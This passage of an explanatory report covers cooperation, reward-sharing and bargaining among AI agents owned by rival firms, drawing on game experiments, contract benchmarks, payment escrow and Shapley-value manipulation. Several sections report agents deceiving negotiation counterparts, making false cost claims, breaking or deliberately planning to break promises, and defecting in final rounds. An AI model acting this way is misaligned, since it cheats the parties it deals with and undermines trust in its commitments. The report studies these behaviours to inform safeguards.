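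| What the agents do | Points without a transfer | Points with a transfer of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One pulls the lever, the other takes the door | −1 and 10 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Both go to the door | −1 each | −1 each |
| Both pull the lever | −1 each | −1 each |

The Escape Room's payoffs include no option for both agents to do nothing and get nothing, although Hua and colleagues describe this as the outcome without a transfer. An agent whose partner is waiting at the door loses 1 point whatever it does, so even a tiny payment would make pulling the lever its better choice. But a truck that refuses to lead can drive alone and lose nothing, so the Escape Room should be easier to solve than the trucks' version of the problem.

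The agents followed a set procedure in which each one announced what it planned to do, proposed a transfer with a reason, and accepted, rejected or countered the other's proposal. Before acting, each agent also had to estimate what everyone could gain by cooperating and judge whether its own plan would help or harm the others. It asked for payment if the plan would help them and offered payment if it would harm them. After the task, it had to add up the group's reward, calculate its own Shapley value and negotiate the final division.

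The formula for this last calculation does not produce a true Shapley value. It uses the same figure for every coalition, which is what the whole group would lose without the agent, so averaging over coalitions has no effect. In the Escape Room, each agent would get credit for all 9 points, and the two would still have to negotiate smaller shares.

To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Hua and colleagues compared four versions, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.

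| Version | Result in the Escape Room |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | The agents consistently failed |
| Ordinary negotiation | They cooperated occasionally |
| Instructions for before the task only | They cooperated, but often shared unequally, in favour of the first to reach an agreement |
| Full procedure | They cooperated and shared almost equally |

So these agents did not arrive at Shapley shares unprompted. They struggled to cooperate at all in the version with ordinary negotiation, which is the only one that shows what they do by themselves. The experiment shows that agents can follow a sharing procedure. But these agents had no owners, and nobody gained or lost money. An owner with money at stake might remove the procedure from their agent's instructions.

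### Longer tasks

In a second game, Raid Battle, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a monster. A hero earns 2 points for attacking but only half a point for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks away from the others. In three games at the easiest level, agents with ordinary negotiation drew the monster's attacks once, while agents with the full procedure did so 17 times. Across all three levels, agents with ordinary negotiation did enough damage to win in none of nine games, while agents with the full procedure did enough in eight of nine.

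The agents then divided the reward, and with the full procedure every hero's share was within three percentage points of the benchmark. The benchmark matches each hero's share of all the damage dealt, healed and blocked, which is a simple count like the Belgian traders' pallets rather than a Shapley value. The result shows that agents can agree on a division when they can count what each one did.

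The agents found fair sharing harder in a simulated software company, where Hua and colleagues compared each agent's share with a benchmark based on a weighted count of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a painting app, the programmer asked for up to 40% and the chief executive for 20%. They settled on 35% and 5%, both within the benchmark range. For a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer got 25% for two decisions, above the benchmark maximum of 12%. The programmer also got 25%, below the benchmark minimum of 31%, despite writing 45 of the 52 lines of code. These agents too had roles but no owners, so no firm lost anything when an agent argued badly.

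### Free-riding in public goods games

In the Escape Room, the agent at the lever can refuse to pull it until the other agrees to pay. Public goods games test what agents do when nobody can exclude those who don't contribute, as with a software fix that becomes public. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. An agent could keep its tokens or put some in a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the contributor, so each agent earns most by contributing nothing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed.

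Before each round, every agent also chose between two groups, each with its own pool. Only one group allowed sanctions, and its members received 20 extra tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. A reward transferred one token from the giver to another member. A punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from another member.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
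|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

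The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less on average than the other models, and o1-mini explained in one round that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. But in their table, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which is evidence against this conclusion. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

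The effect of sanctions is hard to judge because the agents chose their own group. Models that joined the group with sanctions usually contributed more, but they may have been more cooperative to begin with. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always chose that group and still contributed little more than half its tokens. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often. The agents had no owners and the prompt gave them no goal, so the experiment measures what models do by default, whereas a firm would normally tell its agent whose costs to minimise.

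### Newer models

Later experiments suggest that reasoning matters less than which company trained the model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. These included public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with extended reasoning (39.3%) as without it (39.8%). Extended reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate only from 28.5% to 26.5%.

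The differences between companies were much larger. Anthropic's four bigger models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano did so 1.5% of the time. Cooperation could also change sharply from one generation of a company's models to the next. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. A firm that updates its agent could therefore unintentionally turn a reliable partner into a free-rider.

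Some models also cooperated only while doing so could benefit them later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in the tenth and last round, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. An agent like Gemini 3 Pro might be a good partner on a long series of jobs, but its partners would be safer if it owed them nothing going into the last one. The evidence on the strongest models is thin, since each played each game only once against each programmed opponent. The stakes were again only points in a prompt.

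*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open models that fit on one consumer graphics card in a public goods game. People typically contribute about half their money at first and about 15% by the tenth round. Eight of the 11 models with enough data started near the human level, but none ended near it. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less.

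Letting agents punish each other lowered final contributions in four of nine models, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Each agent could give up one point to take three from another, an option that raises contributions among people. Contributions generally fell most in the models that used punishment most heavily. So rival owners should not assume that fines among their agents will work as they do among people.

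Bin Tareaf also found that small changes to the prompt could greatly change a model's behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two options in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking another model, Qwen3-8B, to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points, so reasoning can strongly affect a particular model even if it has no consistent effect across models. These agents had no owners either. A firm that tested its agent with one prompt would learn little about how it behaves with another.

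Changing the payoffs is an alternative to relying on a model's tendencies. Hao and colleagues describe a framework called MAC-SPGG, in which agents contribute one after another, and prove that suitable rewards make contributing the best choice for every agent. If the agents belonged to rival firms, someone would have to fund those rewards.

### Do stronger models win better terms?

The best evidence on unequal bargaining comes from real trades in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once and honoured only the deals from one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Nobody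 knew until the end which version's deals would be honoured.

Stronger agents got better terms. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. A follower's owner could likewise overpay for a leader's work without realising it. But the traders were colleagues exchanging household goods, the price comparisons rely largely on versions of the experiment in which nobody carried out the deals, and both models came from the same company.

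When models come from different companies, the stronger one does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer, in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the joint gain and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%. But when selling to other companies' flagship models, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27%, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48%.

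The clearest benefit of stronger models was that they avoided bad deals. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, while the flagship models never did. Such contracts violate individual rationality, and a program that checks the profit before an agent signs would catch them. The gains and losses existed only in the prompts, so we cannot tell from this study how often a real firm would accept such a contract.

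Which side had the stronger position also had little effect on the prices older models reached. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Most models ended near one of these limits, whichever side had the advantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), another simulation, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, but changing the buyer's moved it by only 2.6. In a platoon, the leader sells the service of leading and the followers buy it, so if the same is true there, the leader's choice of model would matter most. In Project Deal, however, the seller's and buyer's models had about equal effects.

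An agent's instructions may also affect the outcome, depending on what they specify. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In Liang and Xu's simulations, by contrast, each agent was given figures for how costly delay would be, and these accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares. The figures changed what each side would gain by waiting, which an aggressive tone does not. Both agents also knew the figures and had no reason to doubt them, whereas a real competitor might not believe an owner who claimed that waiting cost it nothing.

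### Do agents misstate their costs?

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a limit, the lowest price the seller could accept or the highest the buyer could pay. When both sides knew both limits, they split the gain almost equally, with the buyer keeping 50% to 56%, even though nobody had told them to be fair. The bargaining rules may have helped, because both sides named a price at the same time and deals were set at the midpoint.

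When only one agent knew both sides' price limits, it usually misled the other. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated the informed agent's honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models being tested, though it could compare each statement with the true figures. Some agents made false claims. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller using Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

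Misleading the other side did not help. The better-informed agent got only 28 to 42% of the gain, although bargaining theory predicts that it would get the larger share. If the two rival trucks' agents bargained this way over their €9, the one that knew both figures would get about €2.50 to €3.75. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the low share to uninformed agents opening with ambitious offers and informed agents conceding. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other simulated negotiations. Agents could work out what the other side wanted but failed to use that knowledge over several turns, and opening offers shaped the result.

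Training can make this kind of dishonesty more profitable. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible, it won better prices and its honesty fell by up to 0.7 points. One trained seller got such high prices that the average buyer paid more than the goods were worth to that buyer. When the same training covered both roles, the agents closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available gain. Each firm therefore has a reason to train its agent this way, although all of them could end up worse off. The bargains were one-off and the agents had no owners, so the experiment cannot show whether the risk of losing future business would restrain them.

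Revealing everyone's costs is an obvious remedy, but it can make the division less fair. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, told agents from ten recent models to maximise their own gains in simulated markets. In the simplest, one seller and one buyer took turns to make offers. The score for a deal was

score = 4 × seller's share × buyer's share

An equal split scores 1, and failing to agree scores 0. For the two trucks, a transfer of €5.50 would score 1 and a transfer of €3 would score 0.69.

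Some agents learned only whether a profitable deal existed, while others learned the exact cost and value. With the exact figures, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. For several other models, more time to bargain reduced the advantage of making the first offer. When GPT-6 Sol's agents knew the exact figures, their agreements scored 0.06 on average if the first offer was final and 0.83 if they could exchange up to six messages. Owners who want an even split therefore have reason to avoid take-it-or-leave-it offers.

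Exact figures also prevented some worthwhile trades. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, they led Claude Opus 5.5 agents to hold out for better prices, and the group's gains fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum. The figures were more useful when agents had many possible exchanges to consider: with ten kinds of goods to trade, nine of the ten models achieved larger total gains when they knew each other's exact values. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the figures to a mediator, which proposed deals for the agents to accept or reject, and this captured nearly all the possible gains. Rival owners could likewise report their costs to a neutral service instead of to each other's agents, though each would still have a reason to misreport them.

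Whether agents would exploit that opportunity may depend on how complicated the rules are. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated agents that ranked possible partners and knew everyone's preferences. Agents that misreported their preferences got better partners under a rule that is easy to manipulate, but often ended up with worse partners under a more complex rule. The leader auction is closer to the easily manipulated rule, because the lowest bidder can raise its own pay by bidding more.

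## What makes a promise between rival owners' agents believable?

A leader usually pays first and collects later. In the five-firm example, one firm spends €100 on a thorough search, and each of the other four promises it €25 if the search succeeds. After its agent has found the fault and the €100 is spent, the other four could offer only €5 each. The searching firm would be better off taking the €20 than withholding the repair and getting nothing from them. But it needs at least €16.25 from each to break even on average, so a firm that expects such an offer will not search. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

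The searching firm could also demand almost €60 from each of the others while it is the only one with the repair. Paying in advance doesn't help, because a firm that already has the money gains by not searching. Truck owners can limit the risk by paying as they drive. A follower that owes €4.20 for a 300 km trip could pay 14 cents every ten kilometres, so the leader would never be owed more than 14 cents. Owners can't split a search into small paid stages this way, because it may produce nothing useful until the end.

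### When future jobs are enough

A follower may keep its promise because it wants to take part in later jobs. Suppose the other firms permanently exclude any firm that fails to pay. Each job is worth €28 on average to a follower that pays its share. If δ is the chance that another job follows the current one, the follower can expect δ/(1 − δ) more jobs, so paying is worthwhile if

€25 ≤ €28 · δ/(1 − δ)

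This holds when δ is at least 47%. If the follower owed €250 on one unusually large job, δ would have to be at least 90%. The firms also must not know which job is the last. If they did, no firm would have a reason to pay on that job, and therefore none would have a reason to pay on the one before it.

Exclusion works only if the firms can keep repairs from outsiders, since otherwise a firm gains more outside the group than in it. It also fails if the owner can replace or rename its agent. If a new name is free and the others welcome newcomers, the follower can keep the €25 and return under a new name for the next job, however likely that job is. The others could make every newcomer sit out one job. A renamed agent would then lose €28 if another job came, so paying the €25 would be worthwhile only if δ were at least 89%. But each honest newcomer would also have to sit out a job, missing a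 repair worth €48 on average.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem for strangers who meet online. In each round, players meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat, and newcomers replace some of the players. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, newcomers have to "pay their dues": established players sometimes take advantage of them. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable convention does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the dues reduce the total payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation.

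The dues waste the least when newcomers pay them to established players. If the chance of another job is 90%, the five firms could charge each newcomer about €28 instead of making it sit out, and nobody would miss a repair. But a single fee for everyone keeps out firms with little to gain, and it may still be too low to deter those with the most to gain from cheating.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identifier that each player can get only once. An intermediary checks who the player is and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic signature that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. An agent could then build up a record without revealing its owner. For firms, the intermediary would also have to decide whether two subsidiaries count as one owner.

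### Do current agents keep promises that nobody enforces?

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly the hold-up problem in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. A caterer and a customer had a contract for eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, and nothing forced either to honour it. One side was a language model told to maximise its own gain. The other was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did.

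As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after the final delivery. It earned about 6% more this way than a customer that kept the contract. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract in 16% to 42% of games. One supplier using Claude Opus 5 deliberately stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. Forbidding the models to break the contract first, or telling them that the parties would deal again, cut the rate to between 3% and 13%. But each owner writes its own agent's instructions, so a rival can't be sure that the agent has been told either thing.

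Announcements are even less reliable. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public announcement of what they would do in one-off games, then let them choose their actions privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the announcements were assigned, the models may have treated them as less binding than promises of their own. A later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used ten-round games in which three models planned privately before making announcements. Most of the broken promises were planned. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and models that trusted announcements could lose from the first round onwards.

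An agent can also break a promise without intending to cheat. *Empty Commitments* (2026) notes that an agent may promise something it has no means of doing, or may no longer be running when the promise falls due. In group chats, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, not only the party they had promised. A competitor might therefore cancel a €25 debt by telling the agent to forget it. Owners would be safer recording such debts outside their agents' conversations.

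In theory, repeated dealing and reputation should both help. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared them with two stronger arrangements in four games. They tested five models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% means that everyone defected and 100% means that everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
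|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners each round, with their recent actions visible | 32% |
| The same, with their earlier partners' actions visible too | 23% |
| A mediator that acts for agents that delegate to it | 70% |
| An enforced contract for payments between the agents | 80% |

The repeated games had an 80% chance of another round, enough in theory to sustain cooperation. Reputation did poorly partly because the models used the records badly, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In a simulated population where users gradually switched to the models that scored best, repeated dealing reached 99%. Weak models may therefore explain much of the shortfall in repeated dealing, but a firm cannot choose which model its rival uses.

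### Contracts that carry themselves out

The idea of giving AI agents enforceable contracts predates language-model agents. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In their simplest case, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators lose 1 point each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while its partner loses 3. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other 1.5 points. A lone defector and its partner then lose 1.5 each, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

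They also tested a game in which agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so agents that trained separately neglected it. With contracts, the others could pay the cleaner for each piece of waste it removed, much as followers in a platoon pay the leader. Across the more complex games, agents that trained with contracts nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise everyone's total reward.

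Christoffersen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible set of contracts leads self-interested agents to the best total result. The proof requires that only one agent can propose a contract, though any agent can veto it. If several agents can propose, the guarantee fails. The sole proposer takes the whole gain. If one of the two rival trucks had that role, it would keep all €9 and leave the other no better off than driving alone. The agents also could not break a contract, because it changed their rewards automatically.

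### CT-Bench: contracts that language models write

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let language models negotiate their own terms. In their test, CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the goal and any mistakes. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one that fails gets nothing. The best possible joint score is 140.

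The 80 boards fall into three types:

- On 20 independent boards, both players can finish alone.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version, players cannot hand over chips directly. A player can promise to pay for a certain number of the other's moves, but it can refuse when the time comes. It has a reason to break its promise if it has already received the other's help or has passed the squares where it needed help.

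Before the game starts, the players have up to eight turns to agree on a contract. Wyse and colleagues tested three forms:

- **Coded trades** list the squares on which one player pays for the other. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- **Plain-language trades** cover the same kind of help, but the agreement stays in the players' own words. A separate model, Qwen-3-235B, rereads the negotiation at each move and judges whether the agreement covers it.
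- **Shared points** commit a player that reaches the goal to give the other up to 20 of its points. The game transfers the points at the end, but nobody has to help along the way.

Six models took part, all instructed to be selfish. In the main tests, each played only against a copy of itself. The table gives the joint score as a percentage of 140 and, in brackets, the percentage of non-binding promises that the players broke.

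| Model | No contract | Coded trades | Plain-language trades | Shared points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 97% (13%) | 96% (11%) | 77% (7%) | 99% (12%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% (1%) | 93% (7%) | 79% (0%) | 89% (4%) |
| Llama Scout | 84% (53%) | 83% (47%) | 80% (53%) | 85% (49%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% (23%) | 88% (17%) | 76% (0%) | 73% (14%) |
| Qwen-3-235B | 66% (39%) | 90% (49%) | 81% (29%) | 69% (35%) |
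| Qwen-3-30B | 52% (94%) | 82% (94%) | 60% (87%) | 53% (86%) |
| Average | 77% (32%) | 89% (29%) | 75% (33%) | 78% (30%) |

Coded trades raised the average joint score from about 108 points to 125, but they did not make the players more honest. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises without coded trades, and the same share of its remaining promises with them. Coded trades helped because players had to rely on promises less often. Almost all the improvement came from the three models that had scored worst without them.

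Plain-language contracts did worst on the mutually dependent boards, where both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with coded contracts. The judge wrongly approved only three of 1,155 moves, so its errors don't explain the gap. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few, so the players still needed extra help from each other. Players with a plain-language contract arranged less of this help, often reasoning that the contract was enough.

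On asymmetric boards, Red has no reason to help unless it gains something. In the main version of the game, no model found a deal without a contract that left both players better off than playing alone. Both gained in 6% of games with coded trades, 9% with plain-language trades and 10% with shared points. In a second version, where players could swap chips immediately, both gained in 20% of games even without a contract. This suggests much of the difficulty came from having to rely on a promise.

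Coded trades mostly helped the weaker side. Blue's average score rose by 68% while Red's hardly changed, because the players often agreed to pay for the same number of each other's moves even though only Blue needed help. With shared points, the stronger side sometimes bargained harder. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for its help, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18.

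Even the maximum payment of 20 points can leave Red with less than its Shapley value. Suppose Red can finish by a shortest route alone and score 70, while Blue alone scores nothing and the two together can score 140. The Shapley value gives Red 105 and Blue 35. If Red pays for one of Blue's moves and receives 20 points in return, Red ends up with 85 and Blue with 55. The limit weakens Red's reason to help, and a similar cap on transfers between firms could make a strong leader stay out.

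Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on mutually dependent boards. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged at most 3 points against Qwen-3-30B. When Qwen-3-30B played Red, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43. Coded trades raised GPT-4.1's average to around 50 points. Contracts may therefore matter more between rivals than the main results suggest, because a reliable agent will sometimes meet an unreliable one. But these are fairly old models, and most combinations of model, board and contract had only one game.

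### What can enforce a deal in 2026

CT-Bench's software could transfer chips and points automatically. Owners need to do the same with money, and several tools now partly allow this. The table applies them to the €25 that each follower promises for a successful search.

| Tool | What it secures | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed payment mandate | Evidence that the follower's owner authorised the payment | Whether the search was any good, and who settles a dispute |
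| Direct payment | The leader has the money | Whether the leader then searches |
| Escrow | The money exists, and the follower can't take it back | The verdict on the work |
| Public identity and ratings | A history attached to one identifier | Who owns the agent, and whether the ratings are honest |
| Forfeitable stake | A loss that a new name cannot avoid | Whoever decides that the agent cheated |
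| Owner's legal liability | A claim against an identifiable firm | Whether the claim is worth pursuing |

**Payment protocols** are shared rules for how agents pay. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) lists three from 2025: Google's AP2, Coinbase's x402, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. In AP2, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains, the merchant signs the details of a purchase, and the user, or a provider the user trusts, signs mandates that refer to exactly those details. Nobody can then attach the payment to a different purchase, and signed receipts complete the record. But *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that AP2 doesn't define escrow, compensation or a way to resolve disputes, and proposes an extra layer to supply them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) finds that A2A, a protocol agents use to find and message each other, has no standard place to attach proof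 that an agent has completed a task.

With x402, a program can pay over the web for data or computing using stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes payments that go either directly to the agent or into **escrow**, an account that neither side controls, which deducts fees and later pays the agent.

Escrow addresses hold-up most directly. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, a client deposits the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator either releases the money or refunds it. For the software repair, the four followers would deposit €25 each before the search. They could no longer offer €5 afterwards, and the searching firm would collect the €100 only if the repair passed.

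The evaluator is then the weak point, because a follower's agent in that role could copy the repair, reject it and get the deposit back. The evaluator should be independent and test the repair without showing it to the followers until the payment has gone through.

Escrow can also work when nobody knows the bill in advance, which is common in a search. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes a system in which the client deposits the largest amount it expects to owe. Afterwards, a cryptographic proof confirms the recorded usage, and the escrow program pays the bill and refunds the rest. This protects the client from an inflated bill, but the client could still pay for a careless search.

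**Identity and reputation records** let strangers look up an agent's past. ERC-8004, another Ethereum standard, has one register for agents' identities, one for clients' feedback and one for technical evidence about how an agent runs. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) stress in *Tempting the Agent* that each identity belongs to a blockchain account, which need not be traceable to a known firm. An owner can abandon an identity after cheating, or run several at once to claim a larger share.

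A good reputation also makes cheating more tempting, because clients trust a well-rated agent with more money. **Stakes**, deposits that an agent forfeits if it cheats, can offset this. In Gatta and colleagues' model, leaving aside lost future business and the cost of doing the work well, cheating doesn't pay if

stake ≥ (amount it can take − honest fee − cost of a new identity) / (1 − a)

where a is the cost of tying up each euro of the stake. Suppose an agent handles €1,000 and could steal half of it. Its honest fee is €50, a new identity costs €50, and a is 2%. The stake must then be at least €408. If it handled €10,000 for a fee of €500, the stake would have to be about €4,540, because a new identity still costs only €50. Future business can justify a smaller stake, but only if a cheat cannot quickly rebuild its reputation under another name. Larger stakes also raise the cost of operating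 honestly.

**Legal liability** for an agent's promise can fall on its owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a passenger about a fare, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Both the act and the ruling make it harder for an owner to deny responsibility for what its agent agreed to, though neither settles every dispute between autonomous agents, such as one over an agent that exceeded its instructions.

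But no firm will sue a competitor over €25, especially in another country. The owners could instead sign one agreement that covers all their jobs, names an arbitrator and makes each owner responsible for any agent it uses, whatever name the agent goes by. They could also pay the possible fines into escrow. With the audits described earlier, a deposit of just over €520 from each firm would cover the fine for skipping a search, and the other firms could collect it without going to court.

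## What can break up a coalition of AI agents, and whom can a stable one harm?

Escrow and legal liability can make owners pay what they promised, but neither can keep a group together when its membership changes. The pool of AI agents changes much faster than a pool of trucks, because an owner can register another agent in minutes and a competitor may soon release one that does the same work.

### One owner under two names

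In this invented example, a software repair earns €90 and takes three skills: finding the fault, fixing it and testing the fix. Owner A's agent can find faults, and owner B's agent can do the other two jobs. Neither earns anything without the other, so each owner's Shapley value is €45. B then registers two agents, one for fixing and one for testing. The group now seems to have three equally necessary members. Each gets €30, so B collects €60, and A does the same work for €15 less.

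This is false-name manipulation. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) uses the same kind of example to prove that no sharing rule can always meet Shapley's efficiency and symmetry conditions and also stop owners from gaining by using extra names. These two conditions alone require a split of €45 each between two members and €30 each among three, so any rule that meets them, including the nucleolus, gives B the extra €15.

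Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, calculate how the gain grows with the number of names. If a group has n members, all of them necessary, and one splits into k necessary parts, its owner's Shapley payment grows by a factor of

nk / (n + k − 1)

If B could keep dividing its work, it would get €60 under two names, €67.50 under three and €72 under four. Each extra name adds less, so a registration fee can stop the splitting. At €15 per extra name, B gains nothing from a second one, but at €5 it would still register three names in total. The fee has to grow with what the job earns, since a second name would gain B €150 if the repair earned €900. Honest owners who need several agents would also have to pay the fee.

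An agent gains so much from using false names here because the group needs every part. The Shapley value can do better in other settings. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) models a few large players and many tiny ones that form pools, and finds that Shapley sharing resists false names better than sharing in proportion to size.

### Paying for skills

Owners could avoid the problem by calculating a Shapley value for each skill and paying each owner for the skills it brings. In the example, every skill earns €30, so B gets €60 however many names it uses. That removes the reason to split, but Yokoo and colleagues show that an owner may then gain by hiding a skill.

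Suppose a leader and a follower together gain €60, and the leader's owner has two skills, either of which is enough to lead. A leading skill adds €60 only if it comes after the follower's skill and before the other leading skill, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each leading skill is therefore credited with €10 and the follower's skill with €40. The leader's owner gets €20 by declaring both skills but €30 by hiding one, because the other then looks irreplaceable.

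Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008) propose a remedy in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*. They calculate Shapley values once, for a list of every skill that anyone might have. Whatever skills then turn up, the group divides its earnings in proportion to those values:

pay for a skill = v(S) × its value on the full list / total of these values for the skills in S

Here S is the set of skills that owners declare. In the example, the values on the full list are 40, 10 and 10. An owner that declares both leading skills gets €20. If it hides one, the other skill earns 10/50 of €60, or €12, so hiding costs the owner €8.

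This protection makes the rule less fair. When only one leading skill exists in the group, leader and follower need each other equally, yet the follower gets €48. The leader earns what a replaceable member would, even though no other member could replace it. Ohta and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a rule that hands out all the money and resists these manipulations cannot fully keep Shapley's other three conditions. The loss was usually modest in their simulations, where about a tenth of the money went to different skills than under the ordinary Shapley value.

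Yokoo and colleagues had earlier proposed a version of the core that also resists false names and hidden skills. In the example, it gives the follower the whole €60. Some games have no division that meets its conditions, so they added a fallback, modelled on the least core, that always exists.

All these methods assume that someone knows every possible skill and what each combination would earn. They also assume that no two agents have the same skill, which is unrealistic when an owner can run ten copies of one agent. Burnat and Davidson study copying among firms that sell training data, and propose a method that groups similar items and pays for each group once. In tests on artificial data, sellers who submitted copies under several names earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley sharing, and 0.96 times under the new method. But exposing a clean split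 like B's takes evidence of who owns the agents. Comparing them would not reveal it, because an agent that fixes faults and one that tests fixes have nothing in common.

### What registering owners would fix

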